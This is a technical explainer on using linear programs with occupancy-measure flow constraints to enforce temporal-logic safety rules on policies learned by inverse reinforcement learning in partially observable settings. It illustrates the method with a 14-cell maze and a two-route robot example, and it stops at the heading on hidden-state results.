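# Enforcing temporal-logic safety specifications on learned policies under partial observability with linear programs

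## The problem and its terms

A policy learned from examples, or by maximizing a reward, comes with no guarantee that it will avoid any particular forbidden behavior. One remedy, which draws on formal verification, is to write the prohibition as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for rules about sequences of events, and to compute a policy that satisfies the formula with at least a stated probability. This computation becomes much harder when the machine's sensors reveal only part of its situation. One family of methods approaches the harder problem through linear programs, which are optimization problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) set out the central version in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, and Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) extended it in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs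 that Scales*.

### A robot in a maze

Both papers use a maze of 14 cells. A corridor of five cells runs along the top, and three branches run down from its left corner, its middle and its right corner:

```
s1    s2    s3    s4    s5
s6          s7          s8
s9          s10         s11
s12         s13         s14
(bad)       (exit)      (bad)
```

Researchers have long used mazes of this shape. The "cheese maze" in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) goes back to a 1992 paper by R. A. McCallum. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) still uses this family of mazes and gives a maze's size as the number of columns plus three for every row below the first, so a maze with five columns and four rows has size 14.

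A robot in the maze should leave as fast as possible. It senses only the walls around its own cell, its moves slip with probability 0.1, and it has to satisfy the rule "always avoid the bad cells" with probability at least 0.9. The sensing is what makes this hard, because the 14 cells produce only seven different readings. The two corners and the middle junction each have a reading of their own. But s2 looks exactly like s4, and the six cells from s6 to s11 all look alike: a wall to the east and a wall to the west. Two of those six lead down to the exit and four lead down to a bad cell. The exit and the bad cells do give distinctive readings, but by then the robot is already there. (The benchmark tables in both papers list the Maze with 17 states and 11 observations, so the model as encoded is evidently a little larger than the drawing.)

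Such a problem is, in general, a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has finite sets of states (the cells), actions (the moves) and observations (the wall readings). A transition function $\mathcal{P}(s'|s,\alpha)$ gives the probability that action $\alpha$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, and an observation function $\mathcal{O}(z|s)$ gives the probability of reading $z$ in state $s$. The remaining parts are a starting distribution $\mu_0$, a reward $\mathcal{R}(s,\alpha)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the Maze, each cell always produces the same reading. Some definitions, such as the one in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026), require this, but Djeumou and colleagues also allow noisy sensors. If the agent could see the state,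 the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

The agent can base its decisions only on its history of readings and moves. It can condense this history into a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. After each move, the agent pushes the old probabilities through the transition function, then raises the probabilities of states in which the new reading is likely and lowers the others, so that the total is again one. Djeumou and colleagues give the slip probability without describing the slip. In *Model Repair Revamped* (2021), which has a similar maze, a slipping robot cannot always tell whether its last move had any effect. If a slip leaves the robot in place, a robot that knows it is in s7 and tries to move down sees the same side walls whether or not it slips, so its belief becomes 0.9 on s10 and 0.1 on s7.

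A policy, written $\sigma$, gives the probability of each action, and in a POMDP it may depend only on readings and past actions. The simplest policies are memoryless, meaning that the probabilities depend only on the current reading. In the Maze, a memoryless policy has to use the same mix of moves in all six look-alike cells. If it goes down half the time and up half the time, a robot that starts in s6, two steps above the bad cell s12, has a 1/3 chance of reaching s12 before it gets out at the top of the branch. If the policy goes down only a quarter of the time, that risk drops to 1/13. But in the middle branch, the chance that an attempt from the junction reaches the exit also drops to 1/13, so the robot takes much longer to get there.

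Memory removes the conflict. A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed number of memory states. One function takes the current memory state and reading and gives the probabilities of the actions; another updates the memory. Three memory states are enough for the Maze:

- In the first, the robot goes up whenever it sees side walls and otherwise heads east.
- If it meets the right corner, it switches to the second and heads west.
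- At the junction, whichever side it came from, it switches to the third and goes down until it is out.

If the robot does not start in a bad cell and slips only leave it in place, this controller never lets it enter one. The controller is deterministic as *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2022) defines the term, meaning that the memory state and reading together determine both the action and the next memory state.

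The best policy for a POMDP may need an unlimited record of past observations, so no fixed amount of memory is guaranteed to be enough in general. Djeumou and colleagues therefore limit the policy to a chosen number of memory states. They pair every state of the POMDP with every memory state and look for a memoryless policy on the resulting larger model. Such a policy is equivalent to a finite-memory controller on the original POMDP.

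### Rules about sequences of events

LTL formulas start from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "bad", which is true in s12 and s14. Besides "not" ($\neg$) and "and" ($\wedge$), the language has four temporal operators:

- $\mathbf{G}$, "always". $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{bad}$: the robot never enters a bad cell.
- $\mathbf{F}$, "eventually". $\mathbf{F}\,\text{exit}$: sooner or later the robot gets out.
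- $\mathbf{U}$, "until". $\neg\text{green}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{blue}$: the robot stays off the green region until it reaches the blue one. This example comes from *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), in which a simulated robot moves among colored regions.
- $\mathbf{X}$, "next". $\mathbf{X}\,\text{exit}$: the robot is at the exit after its next move.

Two of these operators are abbreviations. $\mathbf{F}\,a$ is short for "true $\mathbf{U}$ $a$", and $\mathbf{G}\,a$ for "not eventually not $a$". The definition of $\mathbf{F}$ implies that "until" requires its second condition to hold eventually, so a robot that stays off the green region forever but never reaches the blue one breaks the rule. The operators can also be nested. For example, $\mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{F}\,b)$ requires a visit to $a$ and, at the same moment or later, a visit to $b$.

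A safety rule, such as the Maze rule $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{bad}$, requires that something never happens. A single wrong step violates it permanently, but an agent can satisfy it by doing nothing. When Djeumou and colleagues removed the demonstrations and the reward and left only the safety rule, the best policy was mostly to stay put. A reachability rule, such as $\mathbf{F}\,\text{exit}$, requires that something eventually happens, so doing nothing violates it.

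Each of the two kinds can be restated as the other in terms of probability, since avoiding the bad cells with probability at least 0.9 is the same as reaching them with probability at most 0.1. This is convenient for software such as PRISM, a program that checks such probabilities. According to its documentation page *Partially Observable Models*, PRISM supports the temporal rules "eventually" and "until" for POMDPs, and the target must be something the agent can observe. The Maze meets this requirement because the bad cells share a reading that no other cell produces.

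A designer also has to decide how strictly the rule must hold. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (2014) is about controllers that satisfy an LTL rule with probability 1. Djeumou and colleagues instead set a threshold $\lambda$, which is 0.9 in the Maze. In a slippery world, a probability below 1 may be the most that any policy can achieve, but a threshold of 0.9 allows up to one run in ten to enter a bad cell. The threshold applies to the whole run, not to each step. If the risk is 1% per step, the probability that nothing has gone wrong is about 0.90 after ten steps and about 0.37 after a hundred. For a robot that starts in s6, the memoryless policy that goes down half the time has a satisfaction probability of 2/3, which misses the Maze's threshold, and the one that goes down a quarter of the time has 12/13, which meets it.

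### Learning from an expert who may see more

In this work, a "learned" policy is one obtained through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The agent receives demonstrations from an expert instead of a reward function, and an algorithm infers both a reward that would account for the expert's behavior and a policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and derives behavior from it. In the Maze, the reward is a weighted sum of three features: minus one for every step, plus one for the exit, and minus one for a bad cell. The algorithm has to find the three weights from ten demonstrations.

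Both papers take the transition and observation probabilities as given, rather than having the agent learn them, and both list this as a limitation. The map of the walls and the slip rate, for example, are inputs. A satisfaction probability of 0.9 therefore applies to the model and may not hold on a floor more slippery than the modeled one.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, had already extended IRL to POMDPs to avoid setting rewards by hand. An engineer with access to the true states can estimate transition and observation probabilities by counting events, but has no comparable method for the reward, so experts adjust it until the policy looks right. In a spoken dialogue system, for instance, the reward must balance success in a conversation against failure and against the penalty for asking for more information. Choi and Kim searched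 for a reward under which the expert's behavior is optimal. Infinitely many rewards qualify (a reward of zero everywhere makes all behavior optimal), so they preferred those under which the expert's behavior scores much higher than the alternatives. Their largest test problem had 129 states. They did not use temporal-logic specifications, and they assumed that the expert acts under the same limited observation as the learner.

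That last assumption often fails. An expert may see more than the learner does, which Djeumou and colleagues call information asymmetry. For example, an expert who always knows which cell the robot is in goes down from s7 and up from s6. The learner gets the same reading in both cells, so it sees opposite moves in what looks like one situation. Giving the learner the true reward would not be enough either, because the best policy on limited information may not resemble the expert's. This expert never has to find out where the robot is, so its demonstrations don't show how to do it. Djeumou and colleagues treat the LTL rule as side information that makes up for part of the gap, and they test this on the Maze with both kinds of expert.

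### What a rule adds to a reward

The Maze reward already penalizes bad cells. The usual argument for adding a rule is that rewards are limited in what they can express, since a reward on single states and actions takes no account of order. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three notions of a task and proved that, under each, there are tasks that no such reward captures. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". Suppose that always going left and always going right are both optimal. Then left and right are both optimal actions in every state, so a policy that keeps switching between them is also optimal, even though the task was meant to exclude it. Djeumou and colleagues give examples closer to robotics that can each be written in one line of LTL, such as visiting several locations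 in a certain order, or staying on the road on the way to a target and back.

This argument is weaker than it may seem, because a designer can add a record of the past to the state, such as whether the robot has already visited the first location. Conditions about order then become conditions on single states. The method itself treats its formulas in much this way. "Never enter a bad cell" is already a condition on single states, so it needs no record.

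For a rule like the Maze's, the better argument is that a probability threshold means the same thing in every environment. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, hold that rewards are excellent for controlling an agent but hard to use for specifying behavior independently of the environment. The same penalty may produce different levels of risk in a short maze and a long one, and somebody has to work out those levels, whereas a threshold of 0.9 means the same in both.

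Demonstrations contain little information about danger. A competent expert avoids the bad cells, so the demonstrations may include no example of what to do in s9, which is one step above a bad cell. Ten clean demonstrations are also weak evidence that the expert is safe, because an expert who ended up in a bad cell in 5% of runs would still produce them with probability about 0.6.

### The formal problem

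Djeumou and colleagues put these pieces together as follows. Given a POMDP without a reward, a set of demonstrations, an LTL formula $\varphi$ and a threshold $\lambda$, find reward weights $\theta$ and a policy $\sigma$ such that

$$R^{\theta}_{\sigma} = \bar{R}^{\theta}, \qquad H^{\gamma}_{\sigma} \text{ is as large as possible}, \qquad \Pr{}^{\sigma}(\varphi) \ge \lambda .$$

The first condition requires the policy to match the expert's reward. $R^{\theta}_{\sigma}$ is the average discounted reward that the policy collects, and $\bar{R}^{\theta}$ is the average over the demonstrations. The demonstrations record readings and actions rather than states, so the second average weights each state by the belief at that moment. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the Maze, the condition applies to each feature separately. The learner should then take as many steps, reach the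 exit as often and enter bad cells as often as the expert did, with later events discounted.

Many policies can pass this test, and the second condition chooses among them. The quantity

$$H^{\gamma}_{\sigma} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \mathbb{P}(A_t \mid S_t)\right]$$

is the discounted causal entropy, where $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. It is zero for a policy whose action is certain in every state, and it grows as the choice of action becomes more random. Maximizing it gives the policy that matches the expert and otherwise commits itself to as little as possible.

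The third condition is the rule. The designer chooses $\lambda$, though Djeumou and colleagues note that the method could easily search for the best value instead.

There may be no policy that meets all the conditions. Ten demonstrations give only a rough average, and an expert who sees the full state can collect rewards that no learner with the Maze robot's sensors could match. The threshold $\lambda$ may also be higher than any policy in the model can reach. The method therefore moves the requirement to match the expert into the objective, and its linear programs allow the satisfaction probability to fall below $\lambda$ with a penalty.

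## What is proved when the state is visible

If the robot in the maze could observe which cell it is in, most of the difficulty would disappear. We could then find the best policy by solving a linear program, or something close to one, which standard software can do exactly. Djeumou and colleagues adapt this program to hidden states, keeping its unknowns and most of its equations.

### Counting visits

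The obvious unknowns for the optimization are the action probabilities, but they are awkward to work with. A change in what the agent does in one state changes how often it reaches all the others, so the total reward is a complicated function of the policy. It is a much simpler function of how often the agent visits each state and what it does there. For a policy $\sigma$, the discounted visitation counts are

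$$\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{S_t = s\}\right], \qquad \nu(s,\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{S_t = s, A_t = \alpha\}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. So $\mu(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$, with a visit at step $t$ counting as $\gamma^t$, and $\nu(s,\alpha)$ includes only the visits on which the agent takes action $\alpha$. Adding up $\nu(s,\alpha)$ over the actions gives $\mu(s)$. Since the agent is always somewhere, the counts of all states add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. (Djeumou and colleagues print both sums as starting at $t=1$, but their flow equation includes the starting step, so the sums have to start at $t=0$.)

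The counts of different states constrain each other. To be in $s$ at step $t+1$, the agent must have been in some state $s'$ at step $t$, taken some action there, and landed in $s$:

$$\mathbb{P}(S_{t+1}=s) = \sum_{s'}\sum_{\alpha} \mathcal{P}(s|s',\alpha)\, \mathbb{P}(S_t = s', A_t = \alpha).$$

Now multiply both sides by $\gamma^{t+1}$ and add up over all $t \ge 0$. The left side becomes $\mu(s)$ without its first term, which is the starting probability $\mu_0(s)$. On the right, the probabilities add up to $\nu(s',\alpha)$, with one factor of $\gamma$ left over. Hence

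$$\mu(s) = \mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'}\sum_{\alpha} \mathcal{P}(s|s',\alpha)\, \nu(s',\alpha).$$

Under the Bellman flow constraint, the number of visits to a state equals the number of starts there plus the number of transitions into it. Each state has one such equation, and all of them are linear in the unknowns because the transition probabilities are known.

Every policy produces counts that satisfy these equations. What makes the approach exact is that the converse also holds. Take any nonnegative numbers $\nu(s,\alpha)$ that satisfy the flow constraints, with $\mu(s)$ as their sum over actions, and define a policy by

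$$\sigma(\alpha|s) = \frac{\nu(s,\alpha)}{\mu(s)}.$$

Where $\mu(s)=0$, the agent never reaches $s$, so $\sigma$ can choose any action there. Substituting $\nu = \mu\sigma$ into the flow constraints leaves a system of equations in $\mu$ alone, which has exactly one solution for $\gamma < 1$. The true counts of $\sigma$ solve this system, so they must be the numbers we started with. Choosing counts therefore amounts to choosing a policy.

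The derivation of the flow constraint did not assume that the policy is memoryless, so the counts of a policy that uses its whole history also satisfy the equations. The ratio above turns those counts into a memoryless policy with the same counts. Memory therefore does not help when the state is visible and the objective and constraints depend only on these counts.

### The linear program

The total discounted reward is such a function, and a linear one. Each visit on which the agent takes $\alpha$ in $s$ contributes $\mathcal{R}(s,\alpha)$, so the total is $\sum_{s,\alpha} \mathcal{R}(s,\alpha)\,\nu(s,\alpha)$. A limit on some other discounted quantity, such as energy use, has the same form, with a cost $c(s,\alpha)$ in place of the reward. Finding the best policy under such a limit $d$ is then a linear program:

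$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_{s,\alpha} \mathcal{R}(s,\alpha)\,\nu(s,\alpha)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{\alpha}\nu(s,\alpha) = \mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',\alpha}\mathcal{P}(s|s',\alpha)\,\nu(s',\alpha) \quad \text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_{s,\alpha} c(s,\alpha)\,\nu(s,\alpha) \le d, \qquad \nu \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The causal entropy in the objective of Djeumou and colleagues is a nonlinear function of the counts, $-\sum_{s,\alpha} \nu(s,\alpha)\log\big(\nu(s,\alpha)/\mu(s)\big)$. They prove that this function is concave, so the problem stays convex when the state is visible, and every local optimum is also global.

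A Markov decision process with limits of this kind is called a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and restates the linear program in nearly the form above. The survey multiplies the counts by $1-\gamma$ so that they add up to one, which means the limit $d$ must be multiplied by $1-\gamma$ too. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It has a separate set of counts for each step and needs no discount factor. The policy is again a ratio of counts, but it may now differ from step to step. The agent in that paper does not know the transition probabilities. To keep every policy it tries within the limits with high probability, it needs to know one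 strictly safe policy before it starts. Without one, it may break the limits while it learns, but the total violation stays below a constant.

The optimal policy may have to randomize. Kushwaha and colleagues give the intuition that one deterministic policy may break the limit and another may stay needlessly far inside it, while a mixture can meet it exactly. Linear programming also shows how much randomizing is necessary. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more nonzero unknowns than constraints (not counting $\nu \ge 0$). Here there is one constraint per state plus the limit, and each visited state has at least one nonzero count. With a single limit, the agent therefore needs to mix two actions in at most one state. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder to solve in general. Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) require one in *Controller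 Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications*, so they have to solve an integer linear program instead of a linear program.

### From a formula to a set of target states

The linear program can limit costs attached to single states and actions, but an LTL rule applies to a whole run. The standard solution is to build a larger model in which satisfying the rule amounts to reaching certain states.

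The first step turns the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the run one step at a time and changes its own state according to which simple statements are true. For $\mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{F}\,b)$, "visit $a$ and then $b$", three automaton states are enough: $a$ has not happened, $a$ has happened but not $b$, and both have happened. The last state is final because nothing later in the run can undo it.

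The second step combines the automaton and the model into a product. Each state of the product is a pair $(s,q)$ of a model state and an automaton state. Action $\alpha$ leads from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ with probability $\mathcal{P}(s'|s,\alpha)$ if reading $s'$ moves the automaton from $q$ to $q'$, and with probability zero otherwise. The automaton must be deterministic so that each run of the model corresponds to exactly one run of the product. A memoryless policy on the product is a policy on the original model whose memory is the automaton state.

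*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) gives a small example in which this memory is essential. An agent at the start can try to visit one region, which succeeds with probability 0.1 per attempt and returns it to the start either way, or it can leave for another region from which it cannot return. It can visit both with probability 1 by leaving only after its first success. An agent that keeps no record of that success always risks leaving too early. In the product, "at the start, not yet successful" and "at the start, already successful" are different states, so a memoryless policy can visit both regions with probability 1.

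The third step is a graph search for the target set, and the search depends on the type of rule. A rule is co-safe if every run that satisfies it has a finite prefix that confirms it, as with $\mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{F}\,b)$. For a co-safe rule, the target states are the pairs whose automaton state is final. No finite prefix confirms a rule such as $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,a$, "keep coming back to $a$ forever". For such rules, Velasquez and colleagues use a Rabin automaton, which has pairs of state sets $(B,G)$ and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits $B$ only finitely often and $G$ infinitely often.

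The next step is to find the end components of the product. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. It is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from $B$ and at least one from $G$. Once inside an accepting end component, the agent can satisfy the rule with probability 1 by staying there and visiting every state infinitely often. The highest possible probability of satisfying the rule is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. Finding the end components requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are.

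Entering an accepting component does not by itself satisfy the rule, because the agent may leave again or fail to revisit the states it should. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example of a two-state component where one rule requires infinitely many visits to the first state and another permits only finitely many. The agent can satisfy either rule there, but not both in the same run. Their construction shrinks each maximal end component to a single state and adds a one-way exit for every combination of rules that the agent can satisfy together inside the component. Taking an exit represents staying in the component and satisfying that combination, and the exits become the targets. A single rule combined with a reward needs the same care, because the reward may favor different behavior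 once the agent has arrived, but co-safe rules do not have this problem.

The translation scales better with the size of the model than with the length of the formula. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the model but, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the formula, even for a single LTL rule. They point out that the model is typically far larger than the formula. Most rules in this line of work are one line long, so the exponential growth is rarely a problem.

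### Why the rule needs its own counts

Reaching a target set is a matter of visits, so it is tempting to put the threshold directly on the counts $\mu$. The discount factor makes this wrong. Take the maze robot that starts in s6 and goes down or up with equal probability, until it either enters the bad cell s12 or gets out at the top, in s1. Ignoring slips and counting only the first arrival at either end, the flow constraints give these values:

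| | s6 | s9 | s12 (bad) | s1 (out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no discounting | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Without discounting, the count for s12 equals the true risk of 1/3. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it falls to about 0.25, because an arrival after two steps counts as only 0.81 and later arrivals count less. This underestimate is cautious for a target that the agent should reach, but it makes the policy look safer than it is for a bad cell.

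Djeumou and colleagues therefore introduce a second set of counts, $\mu^{\mathrm{sp}}$ and $\nu^{\mathrm{sp}}$, without discounting. For a target set $\mathcal{T}$, their flow constraint is

$$\mu^{\mathrm{sp}}(s) = \mu_0(s) + \sum_{s' \notin \mathcal{T}}\sum_{\alpha} \mathcal{P}(s|s',\alpha)\,\nu^{\mathrm{sp}}(s',\alpha).$$

Apart from the missing $\gamma$, the only change is that the sum leaves out arrivals from target states. If it did not, an agent that reached a target and stayed there would add another visit at every step, and the count would grow without bound. With the outflow cut, the run ends, for the purpose of counting, at its first arrival. Each run then contributes either one arrival or none, and the expected value of a quantity that is always zero or one is the probability that it is one. So

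$$\Pr{}^{\sigma}(\text{reach } \mathcal{T}) = \sum_{s\in\mathcal{T}} \mu^{\mathrm{sp}}(s),$$

and the requirement that this be at least $\lambda$ is one more linear constraint.

Etessami and colleagues proved that such a program is exact for checking several rules at once. They assume a model with absorbing targets (states that the agent cannot leave) and some preprocessing. If any policy reaches each target set with the required probability, then some memoryless policy does too, and this happens exactly when the linear program has a solution that meets the thresholds. Their opening example has three actions. The first reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2, the second reaches only target 2, with probability 0.8, and the third reaches each with probability 0.5. Choosing the first and third equally often reaches target 1 with probability 0.55 and target 2 with probability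 0.25. All the best trade-offs are mixtures of this kind, and the linear program searches through all of them.

A solution is also easy to check. Baier and colleagues use the counts as a certificate. Anyone can put them into the inequalities and confirm the result without trusting the software that produced it, which is useful because verification tools have had bugs. They also note that iterative methods have been faster in practice than linear programming on queries about several targets.

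### Safety rules and runs that never end

Rules like the Maze's, "always avoid the bad cells", fit this scheme less well. Djeumou and colleagues describe $\mathcal{T}$ briefly, as the states "satisfying $\varphi$ with probability 1", which could mean two things. It could mean the states from which some policy can satisfy the rule. If slips only leave the robot in place, a robot that sees its cell can avoid the bad cells forever from any other cell. Its starting cell would then already be a target, and the sum over $\mathcal{T}$ would be 1 for every policy, including one that heads straight for s12. It could also mean the states from which no policy can break the rule any more, such as those after the robot has left through the exit. A robot that stays in s1 forever would then never reach a target and would score zero, although it satisfies the rule.

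It is simpler to count the failures. Make the bad states absorbing, let the counts end there, and require

$$\sum_{s\in\text{bad}} \mu^{\mathrm{sp}}(s) \le 1-\lambda .$$

For the Maze, this is the cap of 0.1 on the probability of reaching a bad cell, now written as a linear constraint.

If the robot starts in s1 and pushes against a wall forever, it visits s1 infinitely many times. The flow constraint would then be $\mu^{\mathrm{sp}}(\text{s1}) = 1 + \mu^{\mathrm{sp}}(\text{s1})$, which no number satisfies, so the linear program rules out this policy even though it is safe. Discounting prevents this because no discounted count can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

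For reachability, Etessami and colleagues handle infinite counts by first removing every state from which no policy can reach a target. In the remaining states, whenever a policy would never reach a target from its current situation, they replace its later behavior with behavior that has a chance of reaching one. This cannot lower the probability of success, so policies with infinite counts can be excluded without loss. But the argument assumes that only reaching targets matters. A robot that also collects a reward while it stays put may lose some of that reward if its policy is changed to make it move.

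Another option is to relax the flow constraint to an inequality, as Baier and colleagues do, so that departures from a state may be fewer than starts plus arrivals. Some flow can then disappear. This is harmless when the requirement is to reach a target with at least a given probability, because missing flow only makes the target harder to reach. It would be a serious error with a cap on bad arrivals, because flow could disappear just before it reached a bad cell. Under a cap, flow may leave the system only where the agent can stay safe forever. The exits from end components, described above, serve this purpose. The robot in s1 takes an exit that stands for "stay here", so its count stays finite.

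In *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025) avoid infinite counts by averaging rewards over time instead of summing them. They make all unsafe states absorbing and give a reward of 1 for every step in a safe state. A run's long-run average is then 1 if it stays safe forever and 0 if it ever fails, because a finite number of safe steps adds nothing to the long-run average. The expected average is therefore the probability of staying safe forever. They prove that the best achievable expected average from a state is at least $\alpha$ exactly when some policy stays safe from there with probability at least $\alpha$.

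This linear program has two kinds of unknowns. The first, $z(s,a)$, is the long-run share of time the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The second, $y(s,a)$, describes the agent's movement before it settles down. An equation much like the flow constraint links them: for each state, starts plus arrivals minus departures equal the long-run share of time spent there. A robot that stays in s1 has $z = 1$ there, and all the unknowns stay finite. The method was tested on two standard control problems, a double integrator and an inverted pendulum. It finds the safest policy but has no task reward, so on its own it does not help the robot leave the maze quickly.

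### One policy, two sets of counts

In the problem posed by Djeumou and colleagues, the reward uses the discounted counts and the rule uses the undiscounted ones. Both sets have to belong to the same policy, which requires

$$\frac{\nu(s,\alpha)}{\mu(s)} = \frac{\nu^{\mathrm{sp}}(s,\alpha)}{\mu^{\mathrm{sp}}(s)}$$

wherever both denominators are positive. Clearing the fractions gives products of unknowns, so the constraint is not linear, even though the state is visible. Leaving it out makes the program linear again, but the solution may then combine the reward of one policy with the safety of another.

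For example, suppose a robot can either do a risky job, which gives a reward of 1 and destroys the robot half of the time, or go home, which is safe and ends the run. If it survives the job, it chooses again. It must get home with probability at least 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.5. A memoryless policy can do the job with probability at most 2/3 each time, for an expected reward of 0.8. A policy that does the job exactly once and then goes home also gets home with probability 0.5, but has an expected reward of 1. The linear program without the link gives a reward of 1.33 and a probability of 1 of getting home, because its discounted counts correspond to a robot that always does the job and its undiscounted counts to one that goes straight home.

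If the reward is not discounted either, the memoryless policy also earns 1, one set of counts is enough for both the reward and the constraint, and the problem disappears. The exact results therefore cover problems in which the reward and the constraint share a discount factor, or in which neither is discounted and the counts stay finite. For the undiscounted case, Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that, under suitable conditions, the linear program has the same optimal value as its dual (the program that computes a multiplier for each constraint).

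Xuan and Wang extend the undiscounted case to two co-safe rules, maximizing the probability of satisfying one while satisfying the other with at least a given probability. They argue that the classical theory does not cover this case because it assumes either discounting or a single target set at which the run ends, whereas here the agent still has to pursue one rule after satisfying the other. Their policy starts in a mixed mode and, once it has satisfied one rule, pursues only the other. They prove that no policy does better than the best one of this form. A linear program over the counts before the switch finds the mixed mode, using values computed in advance for each possible switch.

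They tested this on a grid of four rows and five columns with absorbing barriers. The objective is to visit $A$ and then $B$, and the constraint is to visit $C$ with probability at least $\tau$. This constraint is a reachability rule in the sense used here, although they call it a safety constraint. "Always avoid" is not co-safe, because no finite beginning of a run confirms it. Moves in one corridor slip sideways with probability 0.2, often into a barrier. The best policy for the objective alone meets the constraint up to $\tau$ of about 0.21, and above 0.64 no policy can meet it. Between these values, the policy randomizes in a single cell, and only the probabilities in that cell change as $\tau$ rises. Each linear program took about 0.002 seconds. If no policy can meet the constraint, their algorithm detects this first and stops, whereas Djeumou and colleagues would accept a policy that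 falls short.

### A choice between two routes

A robot can take a short or a long route to a goal. The ground is dry or wet, with probability 0.5 each, and the robot can see which. It receives a reward of 10 for the short route or 4 for the long one as soon as it chooses. The short route reaches the goal safely with probability 1 on dry ground but only 0.6 on wet ground. The long route does so with probability 0.98 on either. The robot must reach the goal with probability at least $\lambda = 0.9$, and the objective has no entropy term.

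The robot chooses only once, at step 0, where the discount is $\gamma^0 = 1$. The discounted and undiscounted counts for the choice are therefore the same numbers, and the difficulty with two sets of counts does not arise. There are four unknowns, and the linear program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & 10\,\nu(\text{dry},\text{short}) + 4\,\nu(\text{dry},\text{long}) + 10\,\nu(\text{wet},\text{short}) + 4\,\nu(\text{wet},\text{long})\\
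\text{subject to}\quad & \nu(\text{dry},\text{short}) + \nu(\text{dry},\text{long}) = 0.5,\\
& \nu(\text{wet},\text{short}) + \nu(\text{wet},\text{long}) = 0.5,\\
& \nu(\text{dry},\text{short}) + 0.98\,\nu(\text{dry},\text{long}) + 0.6\,\nu(\text{wet},\text{short}) + 0.98\,\nu(\text{wet},\text{long}) \ge 0.9,\\
& \nu \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The two equations are the flow constraints, and the inequality says that the target count is at least $\lambda$.

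This program is small enough to solve by hand. Always taking the short route earns 10 but succeeds with probability only $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, which is 0.1 too low. Switching to the long route on dry ground would cost reward and make the robot slightly less safe, so it should never do that. On wet ground, each unit of $\nu$ moved from the short route to the long one raises the success probability by 0.38 and costs 6 in reward. The robot has to move $0.1/0.38 = 5/19$, which gives:

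| $\nu$ | short route | long route |
|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.5 | 0 |
| wet | 9/38 ≈ 0.237 | 5/19 ≈ 0.263 |

Dividing by $\mu(\text{wet}) = 0.5$ gives the policy. The robot always takes the short route when the ground is dry and takes it with probability 9/19, or about 47%, when the ground is wet. The reward is $10 \times (0.5 + 0.237) + 4 \times 0.263 \approx 8.42$, and the satisfaction probability is exactly 0.9.

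The robot randomizes between actions in only one state, consistent with the counting argument. The best policy that follows the rule without randomizing takes the short route when it is dry and the long route when it is wet. This policy succeeds with probability 0.99 but earns only 7.

The threshold applies to the average over both kinds of ground. This policy succeeds with probability 0.8 on wet ground, but its certain success on dry ground raises the average enough to meet the threshold. A designer who also wants 0.9 on wet ground has to add that as a separate constraint. The robot can then take the short route on wet ground with probability at most 4/19, and the reward drops to about 7.63.

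The optimal policy also fails at the full permitted rate of 10%. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) criticize this behavior where failure is catastrophic, because the optimization may then favor low-cost failures. Their simulated delivery robot, which has to succeed with probability 0.6, sometimes abandons the delivery to save energy. They propose counting only the costs of safe runs, since a crashed robot's battery use doesn't matter. In their simulation, this lowered the average cost of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7. Counting only successful runs would not change the choice of route here. The short route on wet ground would still be worth 6 and the long one 3.92, so the robot would still take the short route as often as the threshold allows.

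## What is proved when the state is hidden

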